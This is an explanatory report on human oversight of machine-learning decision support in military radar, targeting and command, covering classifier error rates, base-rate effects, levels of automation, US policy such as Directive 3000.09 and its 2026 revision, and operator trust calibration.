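# Human oversight and interface design for machine-learning decision support in military sensing and command

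## How machine learning enters military sensing and command

Military decision support systems are computer programs that help operators and commanders understand a situation and decide what to do. Armed forces have used them since the 1950s, at first to follow aircraft on radar. Programmers wrote the rules of these older systems. In machine learning, engineers instead supply many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. An AI decision support system is software that uses machine learning to give a person information or recommendations, and leaves the decision to them. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what such a system proposes.

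Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give a simple example of older decision support software, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer can redo that calculation on paper, but it is often hard to follow how a learned model gets from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution against the word "support" because it implies that the software helps. They argue that in many cases the software appears to weaken the human role.

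### From radar echo to decision

Suppose an unknown aircraft enters the coverage of an air-defence radar. The radar sends out pulses of radio energy, and the aircraft reflects a little of it back. The receiver picks up this echo along with noise and clutter (unwanted echoes from rain, birds, wind turbines or the ground). Detection is the judgement that a signal comes from an object of interest. Conventional software compares the signal's strength with a threshold and masks known clutter with a stored map. A learned detector can also use the signal's shape, which helps when clutter is as strong as the target's echo. The operator rarely sees this step and at most adjusts a sensitivity setting.

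Each detection becomes a plot, with a position, a speed towards or away from the radar and a signal strength. Tennebø's master's thesis on artillery radar, *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets* (2022), describes a track as a series of plots that the system attributes to one object. Tracking software predicts where the object should appear next and looks for a plot nearby. When objects fly close together, the software can assign one object's plots to another's track. Machine learning can improve the matching, and an operator who notices a mix-up can split or delete the track.

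The next step, classification, labels the object by type, such as airliner, fighter, helicopter or drone. Hand-written software checks speed, height and echo size against fixed limits. Learned classifiers can also use fainter patterns, such as the small frequency shifts that rotor blades and engine fans add to an echo (the micro-Doppler signature). The operator compares the label with other available information, perhaps a camera image.

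Identification is the judgement of whether an aircraft is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. Correctly classifying the aircraft's type does not settle this, since two opposing air forces may fly the same type. Conventional systems send a radio query to the aircraft's transponder and compare its path with flight plans and air corridors. A learned model can combine such clues into a score or flag unusual behaviour. Neither kind of software is good at gathering new evidence, which people can do by calling the aircraft by radio or telephoning a neighbouring unit.

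Threat evaluation then ranks the tracks. The older method calculates how soon each track could reach the defended asset, while a learned model may also predict a route or an intention from past cases. Weapon assignment matches the available weapons to the ranked threats by range, stock and time. Both conventional and learned software can propose a pairing, and the operator checks for anything the software may have missed, such as a friendly aircraft beyond the target. Finally, a person with the authority to do so approves or refuses the attack, a decision that carries duties under international humanitarian law.

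Errors at one step in this chain carry into the next. If the tracking software has mixed up two aircraft, the classifier uses the wrong speed, and the threat ranking then uses the wrong class. The approving commander sees a map symbol that shows little about how uncertain each earlier step was.

### Thresholds, false alarms and confidence scores

*EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by their sound, sets out the standard definitions. The probability of detection is the chance of an alarm when a drone is there, and the probability of false alarm is the chance of an alarm when none is:

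P_d = Pr(alarm | drone), P_fa = Pr(alarm | no drone)

A missed detection is a drone that raises no alarm, so its probability is 1 − P_d, where P_d is the probability of detecting a drone that is present. Lowering the threshold raises both P_d and the probability of a false alarm, P_fa, so the system detects more drones but also raises more alarms for other sources, such as lawnmowers. Many radars use a constant-false-alarm-rate threshold, which rises and falls with the background noise to keep P_fa steady, but this doesn't remove the trade-off.

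A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *EchoHawk* gives detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and its neural network works on one-second stretches of sound. If each second counts as a separate case, an hour without drones would produce about 36 false alarms at the 1 per cent rate and 360 at the 10 per cent rate. When hostile tracks are rare, most flags can be wrong. If ten of 1,000 tracks are hostile, software that flags 90 per cent of the hostile tracks and 5 per cent of the rest will flag nine hostile tracks and about 50 harmless ones, so any given flag has roughly a 15 per cent chance of being right. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Many false alarms are tolerable on a ship under missile attack, but not at a battery beside a civilian air route if its crew acts on them.

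Classifiers usually give each known class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Displays often present the highest as a confidence score. "Fighter, 0.92" means that the track resembles the fighters in the training data far more than the other classes. It amounts to a 92 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked, under conditions like the present ones, that about 92 in 100 tracks with that score are fighters. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods for data unlike the training data, describes a further problem, which is that the scores cover only known classes. An object of a new kind still receives scores that add up to 1, and one of them may be high enough to pass the minimum that developers have commonly set on the assumption that unknown objects would fall below it.

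### Classifying artillery projectiles

The ARTHUR radar, made by the Swedish company Saab, locates artillery by tracking part of a projectile's flight and calculating backwards to the weapon and forwards to the point of impact. Air resistance depends on the type of projectile, so misidentifying the type shifts both points. The warning may then go to the wrong village and the return fire to the wrong field. Tennebø, a Saab employee with access to the company's recordings, compared its hand-written classifiers with several machine-learning methods.

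The archive held over 200,000 tracks. Many had no reliable record of what the crew had fired, some were duplicates, and others showed birds, helicopters or weather. After checking, 2,259 tracks remained, just over 1 per cent. They fell into six classes: light and heavy mortars, guns and rockets. The most successful method was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and adds up their contributions. Tennebø divided the tracks into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. Saab's existing six-class software labelled 85.2 per cent of tracks correctly. XGBoost reached 97.9 per cent with four features of the whole track (firing angle, firing velocity, echo size and acceleration), and 98.4 per cent after tuning with seven measurements from the individual plots. A tree from a related method split the data first at a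 firing angle of 45.4 degrees, close to the 45 degrees at which gunners separate high-angle from low-angle fire.

This is a real improvement, but comparing the two figures somewhat overstates it. Most of the old software's mistakes were confusions between light and heavy versions of one weapon, and its accuracy was 0.969 when these were merged. The old software also returned "none" for 57 projectiles, which the accuracy figure counts as errors, although an operator may well prefer "none" to a wrong label. Tennebø also tuned XGBoost on the same tracks later used to test it.

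Accuracy also gives all projectiles and all mistakes equal weight. There were 892 heavy-gun tracks and only 16 heavy-rocket tracks, so a classifier that got every heavy rocket wrong could still score 0.993. The old software got every heavy rocket wrong. XGBoost did much better, but with only the first second of each track, its accuracy was 0.964 overall and 0.650 for heavy rockets. Tennebø treats a label that takes more than 20 seconds as normally too late. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, since calling a light mortar heavy is less serious than reporting a flock of birds as a rocket attack or missing a real attack.

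All 16 heavy rockets came from one firing session, and the 37 light-gun tracks from two. The test kept the plots of each track together but did not separate sessions, so rounds from the same session could appear in both the training and test data. An earlier thesis at Saab, *On Data-Driven Filter Development in Airborne Radar Systems* (Raudberget and Sandberg, 2020), suggests how much this can matter. Raudberget and Sandberg trained a neural network to recognise aircraft types from the radar echoes of airliners near Gothenburg, recorded on three days with an airborne radar standing on the ground. The network scored 0.80 across 19 classes on a random split of the data. When they trained it on the two March days and tested it on the February day, it scored 0.39, even with only five classes to choose from. Boeing 737-800s made up almost 40 per cent of the February samples, so a program that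 always answered "737-800" would have done as well. When they covered parts of the radar image one at a time, they found that the network reacted strongly to areas far from the aircraft, because it had learned the background. On 150 samples of a single Airbus type, recorded with the radar in flight, accuracy was 0.008. That sample is too small and narrow to be strong evidence alone, but the gap between recording days is hard to dismiss. *EchoHawk* warns of the same fault, "session-level data leakage", in its subtitle.

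The 0.984 result also does not cover weapons that the radar has never recorded, because every sample in Tennebø's data came from a known type. He warns that new projectiles or firing geometries may produce wrong labels. An engineer who writes rules by hand can at least add a fail-safe for unseen cases. The test also did not include jamming, an enemy's deliberate disturbance of radar.

Both theses come from an earlier stage of the field, and research in 2026 has worked on several of these gaps. *P-SER* (2026) examines how to add new classes of target to a radar classifier after its first training. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) addresses returns unlike the training data, and *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) addresses recognizing a target and the jamming around it at the same time. Yerushalimov and Vovchuk (2026), in *μDopplerTag*, report reliable drone classification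 at a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 7 decibels, where the signal is about five times as strong as the noise. Their method depends on resonant stickers on the drone's blades, so it may suit air-traffic management but not the classification of enemy drones, which will not carry the stickers. Outsiders mostly do not know how well fielded military classifiers perform. Tennebø found no earlier published study of machine learning for ballistic projectiles and suspected that manufacturers do not publish their results.

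### The radar console and the command platform

A radar operator has seconds to assess a handful of tracks, and software has done most of the sorting before anything appears on the screen. Counter-drone systems now combine radar with radio monitoring, cameras, thermal imaging and microphones. Doroftei and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of these systems depends on the interface through which operators read the data as well as on the sensors.

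A command platform, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, serves a staff that works over minutes or days and has time to order another image or ask a second analyst. Its material can include satellite images, intercepted communications, biometric data and maps. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) handbook on military AI lists data fusion, surveillance and decision support for command among the uses of the technology. A staff may also rely on a database entry that is years out of date and has passed through many hands, with no new sensor reading to contradict it. This kind of error rarely arises for an operator at a sensor console.

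The two settings sit at different points of the targeting cycle, the process by which armed forces choose, attack and review targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into four phases:

1. setting the overall goals;
2. identifying targets, listing them and choosing the means of attack;
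3. carrying out the mission;
4. assessing the result.

In practice the phases overlap and repeat. The air-defence console belongs to phase 3. Command platforms do much of their work in phase 2, where software nominates and ranks targets, but they can also help track a target during the mission and estimate damage afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun see serious use in phase 1 as more of an aspiration for now. They stress that a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees, so a system can affect the outcome well before anyone asks for approval.

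### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from decision support by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, whereas the same error in a decision support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it.

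That safeguard depends on how a unit uses the equipment, and sometimes on which mode it selects. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode and an auto-fire mode. According to Tennebø, an artillery-locating radar of the type Saab makes can send its reports manually, semi-automatically with a person in the loop, or fully automatically, within seconds of detection. A unit can limit the automatic reports to projectiles from one zone, or to those whose estimated origin is accurate enough. The radar itself cannot fire, but its reports could go to a gun battery where an officer must approve each return shot. On the first day, she might check the coordinates against a map, ask what is nearby and reject some requests. Two weeks and several hundred reports later, under fire and with no complaints about earlier shots, she might approve each one in two seconds. The battery would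 still nominally have a decision support system, but the zone and accuracy settings would now select the targets, and the officer would have become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

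## What counts as human oversight

An officer who approves each return shot in two seconds still meets the most common description of human control over weapons, because no gun fires until she agrees. Researchers, campaigners and governments use several terms for the human role in such decisions, some describing who takes the last step and others how good the decision is. Official statements often switch between the two.

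### Loops and levels

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person tells it to. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) made the distinction familiar in the debate on weapons and added a third category, human out of the loop, for weapons that act without any human input.

Engineers have a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows:

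1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
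10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A human is in the loop up to level 5, and level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. If an operator loses her data link, the attack does not happen at level 5 but can go ahead at level 6.

The 2000 paper also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A command platform might select which satellite images to collect, find the vehicles in them and rank the results with almost no human input, yet stay at level 5 for the choice of target. "In the loop" describes only that third stage. Suppose that analysts in one headquarters look through 40 images and use software to measure what they find, while in another the software searches 40,000 images and shows twelve to the officer in charge. The officer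 in each headquarters has the same approve button. The second officer can reject any of the twelve images, but she will not see the ones the software discarded, even if one of them would have changed her decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They were readier to accept high automation in gathering and analyzing information than in choosing an action, at least where mistakes could do serious harm. That advice fits targeting only in part, because software that ranks potential targets has already done some of the choosing before anyone decides.

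### Control, judgment and involvement

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person presses a button without knowing what it will do. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in 2018, with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon whose commander wants to spare ambulances should not attack one. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Having a person approve every target does not guarantee that either condition is met,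 and a weapon could in principle meet both without such approval.

Governments have mostly chosen looser words. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon. The British Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Australia, in a 2019 paper for the same UN talks, described a "system of control" that includes legal review, design, testing, training, rules of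 engagement, the use of the weapon and the review afterwards.

None of the three wordings requires a person to approve each target. The Australian wording spreads control most widely, which is realistic because a badly chosen training set can do damage that no operator could repair. But it also makes it easier for everyone in the chain to assume that someone else checked the target. The British wording includes setting the weapon's operating limits as a possible form of human involvement, so it is at least clear that a person may have no part in choosing an individual target.

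These phrases came from debates about weapons and fit decision support awkwardly. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI more generally. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Endorsing states agree to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias, which means following wrong automated advice or missing a problem because no alert appeared. They also agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

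### The argument from approval

A simple defence of decision support is that human oversight remains intact because the software only advises, and a person approves every target and can refuse any of them. A Pentagon official made a version of this argument to the news site NOTUS in June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the official's statement that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command.

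The second of the official's two claims is easier to defend, because an approval step does identify a responsible person. Whether that person will catch a mistake depends on whether she has time, independent information, competence, the authority to refuse, and a real chance of detecting an error. Defenders of approval can fairly ask critics to compare her with the staff who did the same work before the software was introduced, who faced the same pressure and made their own mistakes, rather than with an ideal reviewer.

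Suppose an officer needs 12 minutes to check a proposal properly. She can then check 40 in an eight-hour shift. If the software sends her 200, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. That may still be enough. Much of the 12 minutes may have gone on finding files and copying coordinates, which software does well, and she can spend less time on clear cases and more on doubtful ones. But she has to know which cases are doubtful, and a high confidence score isn't a reliable guide, because an object of an unknown kind can also receive one.

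Air defence may leave little time for human approval. *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, published in The Cipher Brief, reports an example that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a Senate hearing in May 2026: a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person could hardly deliberate much before approving a shot in that time, so human oversight of such a weapon has to lie mainly in decisions people make beforehand about where it operates, what it targets and when it must stop.

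An officer needs independent information to catch errors in the database behind a proposal. Comparing the proposal with that database shows only whether the software copied the entry correctly. Suppose ten of 100 proposals are wrong, six because the database is out of date and four because the model misread an image. An officer who relies only on the database will pass all six outdated entries, however long she takes. Reviewers may know things the database doesn't, as when an officer who served in the district remembers that a barracks has closed. An analyst, a weapons specialist and a lawyer at headquarters may also review the same proposal, which adds substantial protection if they draw on different sources but little if they all read the same file.

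**Competence.** The approver has to know the subject, such as what an ammunition store looks like from above, and also where the software tends to fail. For example, when Tennebø's projectile classifier had only the first second of a track, it was far weaker on heavy rockets than its overall accuracy suggested. An operator who knows this can wait for more data before accepting that label. Pilots learn how an altimeter fails and what to compare it with, even if they can't explain how it works inside. An approver needs the same sort of knowledge about a classifier, but it is harder to get because the failures depend on what the training data left out. Competence can also fade, and an analyst who has approved the software's findings for two years may no longer be able to produce her own.

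Every approver has formal authority to refuse a proposal. Armed forces also train officers to stop an attack that looks wrong, and the law obliges them to. But this authority can weaken in practice when refusing is harder than approving. If approval takes one click, while refusal requires a written justification and brings a call from a superior about the delay, a tired officer will refuse only when she is certain. The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether officers are free to refuse, because a unit that refuses one proposal in 500 may have excellent software or a staff that has stopped checking the proposals.

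**A real chance of detecting error.** The other four conditions feed into this one, but attention matters too, and people attend less closely to a source that is nearly always right. If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *d* is the chance that the approver detects a wrong one, then among *N* proposals

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − d).

If 5 of 100 proposals are wrong, an approver who detects 80 per cent of the errors lets one through, and an approver who detects 10 per cent lets through four or five. It is reasonable to prefer even the weaker check to none if the number of proposals stays at 100, but the number may rise. If commanders accept a faster pace because a person approves everything, and that pace reduces her detection rate from 80 to 10 per cent, a headquarters that now handles 300 proposals will approve 13 or 14 wrong ones, compared with one at the slower pace.

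The reply about comparing like with like is still relevant. A staff without software also uses old databases and gets tired, and software that halves *e* could outweigh some loss in *d*. Settling this requires measuring both quantities under working conditions, with and without the software, because the existence of an approval step cannot settle it.

Strength in one of the five conditions cannot make up for weakness in another. More time cannot replace independent information, and an expert who notices an error achieves nothing if she cannot refuse approval. It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest condition first when assessing an approval procedure.

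### The same click in two command posts

In a hypothetical case, software flags a warehouse at the edge of a town as an ammunition store, with a score of 0.93. A major clicks "approve", and the log records her name, the time and the target number. The warehouse is full of shells, as the software predicted.

In the first command post, this is her fourth proposal of the morning, and no one needs an answer before noon. The display shows the date of each piece of evidence, and she notices that the report linking the building to the enemy is 19 months old. She asks for a new drone image, which a different unit supplies, and an analyst who has not seen the score identifies military lorries and blast walls in it. She knows from training that the software tends to confuse ammunition stores with other fenced warehouses. Last week she refused two proposals, and her commander thanked her for one of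 the refusals. She approves this proposal after 35 minutes.

In the second post, the officer is reviewing her sixtieth proposal since breakfast, and a clock on the screen gives her 40 seconds. She sees the score and the undated picture the software used. She had one afternoon of training on the system. She would have to fill in a form to refuse, and the daily briefing lists how many targets each officer has processed. She looks at the picture, finds a fenced building where the software reported one, and approves the proposal.

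The log entries are identical apart from the time, and both decisions were correct. But suppose the army had moved out a year earlier and an aid agency had begun storing flour in the building. In the first post, the new image would very probably have shown the change, and the major would have refused. In the second, she would have clicked as before. Oversight is effective when a wrong proposal would probably have led to a different decision. It is nominal when the procedure contains an approval step but the decision would have been the same either way. So neither the log nor a run of correct results is enough to tell effective oversight from nominal oversight.

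### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state" but not that phrase. Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), also objects that the phrase is undefined.

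The directive sets out how the department may approve autonomous weapon systems. It is therefore more permissive than keeping a human in the loop, which is how Pentagon spokespeople often describe the policy and what the official who spoke to NOTUS attributed to the directive. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and three again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that select equipment rather than people as targets when defending a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks.

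Several of the directive's other requirements come close to the five conditions. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine. The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the data sources. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must regularly review whether that training covers the system's limits. The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a system failure. It does not set a minimum time for a decision, require a source of information independent of the system, or include a measure of how often operators detect errors.

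For decision support, the scope of the Department of Defense's directive matters more than any of these requirements. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, including those whose software finds, identifies and prioritises potential targets or brings them to the operator's attention. Target-ranking software built into a missile battery therefore falls under the directive, but does not need the senior review. On the most natural reading, the same software on a headquarters computer with no weapon attached falls outside it, even if its recommendations end up at the same battery. The department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reprints, apply to AI more widely and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they also leave "appropriate" undefined.

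### The revision ordered in June 2026

Michael told the same Senate hearing that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of adversaries' new capabilities and US lessons from the war with Iran, The Cipher Brief reported. He expected the policy to change more often and to set different rules for different levels of risk. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September.

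A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that such a short deadline might leave no time to analyse the risks, including accidental attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries. Two of his six questions go beyond weapons and mention AI decision support by name. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software's target recommendations, and which staff were working to limit the civilian harm such systems might cause. He requested answers by 26 June but had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

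Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive's wording, and that Congress could help by writing the human role in decisions on the use of force into law. His expectation about reliability is plausible for weapons that fail visibly. It is less convincing for decision support, because a strike based on a wrong recommendation that someone approved may look successful until an investigation finds otherwise.

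No public report of a completed revision had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon may have met it without announcing it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose what to attack, without making it public, and the change became known only when Bloomberg obtained the text. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter describes present practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale, that is a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7. The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the manual does not provide any such guidelines. When asked about the text,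 a Pentagon official repeated that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and add detail to the phrase about human judgment. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, revert to manual control in an emergency, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. NOTUS adds that the draft would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would extend the phrase from weapons to decision support.

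Reporters disagree about how much the list settles. Liang presents it as spelling out what judgment requires, while NOTUS finds that the draft does not explain what the judgment would look like. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the listed items are features of equipment. Records of the software's logic would help investigators afterwards, and would help the major in the second command post if she had time to read them. Nothing in the list as Liang gives it would limit her to fewer than sixty proposals. Another provision, which bears more directly on the approver, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that these systems work as intended, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

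The House version is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let the department decide how. It would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed it on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, 50 to 46, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and the overall level of spending rather than to the AI provisions.

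The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff of the two armed services committees began merging the texts in September without a Senate vote. In early December the bill was in final negotiations, and legislators expected they might attach it to a stopgap spending measure, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key legislators feared the annual bill would fail for the first time in decades. At that point neither version's AI provisions had become law, and the 2023 directive remained the latest published statement of the policy.

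### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

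The two sides disagreed about who may set limits on military use, and about weapons that attack without human approval. As Liang describes it, the safeguard on weapons did not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Claude was reportedly used for such work during the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, and helped to organise about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in the decision, who can at least notice an absurd proposal and refuse it. But it does not regulate how long she has, what she can see or whether anyone will let her refuse, so both command posts in the invented case would have complied with it.

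## Trust calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

An officer with 40 seconds for each proposal cannot check it from scratch, so she has to decide how far to rely on the software. Psychologists study this as a question of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach her goals when she is unsure of the outcome and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a target or leaving a track unexamined because the software labelled it friendly. Trustworthiness is how well the system does the job under the conditions at hand, whatever its users believe.

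Operators' reliance on a system often doesn't match their trust in it. A radar operator with 60 tracks to watch may distrust a classifier but still accept its labels because she has no time to examine each track. Her colleague may trust the classifier but not use it because unit rules require a visual check. The same mismatch can appear when armed forces adopt a system. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve these technologies without trusting them.

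Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the automation fully. A user's trust can rest on the system's record, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. The record alone is an unreliable basis, because operators with the same equipment will see different numbers of mistakes and form quite different opinions of it. If a classifier is right 99 times in 100 and ten operators each check 100 of its labels, about four will see no mistakes and perhaps one will see three or more.

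Lee and See use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" for rejecting what a capable system can do. Other writers call these over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. An operator may accept a label outright, glance at the camera first, or use the label only to decide which track to examine next.

Calibrated trust lies between these two failures. *The more you know* (2019), a paper on automated driving, describes it as trust that exactly matches a system's capabilities and actual performance. Matching the system's average performance is not enough. An operator who trusted every label from Tennebø's projectile classifier equally could be right about its average performance and still trust it far too much when the projectile was a heavy rocket.

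### Calibrated scores and calibrated trust

Engineers use the word "calibration" for a property of the software alone. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

Pr(label is correct | score = s) = s

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system matches the system's capabilities. It differs from model calibration, which compares the model's scores with outcomes and does not involve a user. Either can be poor when the other is good.

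An operator's trust can be poorly calibrated even when a classifier's scores are well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated when the scores are not. For example, a classifier's 0.9 labels might be right 90 times in 100. One operator treats any score above 0.8 as certain, so she accepts the ten wrong labels in every hundred without checking them. Another has ignored the classifier since it mistook a helicopter for a drone last week, although his own judgement is right only 75 times in 100. A third operator uses a worse classifier, whose 0.9 labels are right only 60 times in 100. She knows this from keeping a tally, so she checks each label against the camera.

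A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. Almost 40 per cent of the samples in Raudberget and Sandberg's February recordings were of 737-800s, so a program that labelled every aircraft "737-800" with a score of 0.4 would have been well calibrated on those recordings, but it could not have distinguished one aircraft from another.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. A classifier might label 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 0.1 per cent of friendly tracks "hostile". In a test with equal numbers of each, more than 99.8 per cent of its "hostile" labels would be right, and a score of 0.999 beside the label would be fair. The same score would be far too high at a battery where hostile tracks are rare.

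### When nearly every track is friendly

Let *d* be the share of hostile tracks that the software labels hostile, *f* the share of friendly tracks that it wrongly labels hostile, and *R* the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one. Then

share of "hostile" labels that are right = d ÷ (d + R × f).

The classifier that did well on the balanced test detects 95 per cent of hostile tracks and labels 0.1 per cent of friendly ones hostile. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, only about 19 per cent of the tracks it labels hostile are hostile (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4)). It labels about four friendly aircraft hostile for each hostile track it finds. If the false-hostile rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the share of correct hostile labels falls to about 2 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 40)).

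Overall accuracy does not show this. The better of the two classifiers is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but a program that labelled every track friendly would be right 99.98 per cent of the time and would never detect an attack.

When the label "hostile" appears on an operator's screen, the chance that the track is hostile rises from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 5. The track therefore deserves her attention ahead of almost everything else, but the aircraft is still probably friendly. If she had to choose at once between firing and holding fire, then on a simple count of losses, firing would make sense only if letting a hostile aircraft through were more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly one.

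Usually she can look for more evidence first. If 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of friendly ones fail to answer a radio call, a missing answer raises the chance that the track is hostile from 19 to about 81 per cent. This holds only if the "hostile" label and the missing answer are independent pieces of evidence. An electrical fault that disables both an aircraft's transponder and its radio could cause both, and the missing answer would then add very little information.

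Software that found every hostile track would raise the share of "hostile" labels that are correct only from 19 to 20 per cent. To make half of those labels correct, engineers would have to reduce the share of friendly tracks mislabelled as hostile to about 1 in 4,200.

How much a crew should trust a "hostile" label also depends on the ratio of hostile to friendly tracks. During a large raid, with four friendly tracks for each hostile one, about 99.6 per cent of the same classifier's "hostile" labels would be right, even though the software is unchanged and the screen may look the same. A crew that expects a raid will therefore read the label very differently from a crew that expects allied traffic. The American Patriot crews who shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq in 2003 had deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced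 by military AI applications*.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 comes from that war. Brookings takes it from a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, which counted 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days. Those counts give about 4,600 to 1, so the panel's figure is rounded. More importantly, it compares flights with attacks rather than tracks with tracks. One flight can produce tracks at several batteries or at none, and one attack can involve several missiles. No single crew saw all 41,000 sorties, and the ratio at a particular console could easily have been ten times lower or higher. With a 0.1 per cent false-hostile rate, about 70 per cent of hostile labels would have been correct at the lower ratio and about 2 per cent at the higher one. The calculation shows how strongly the reliability of a hostile label depends on the ratio, but it does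 not estimate how often the Patriot's labels were wrong.
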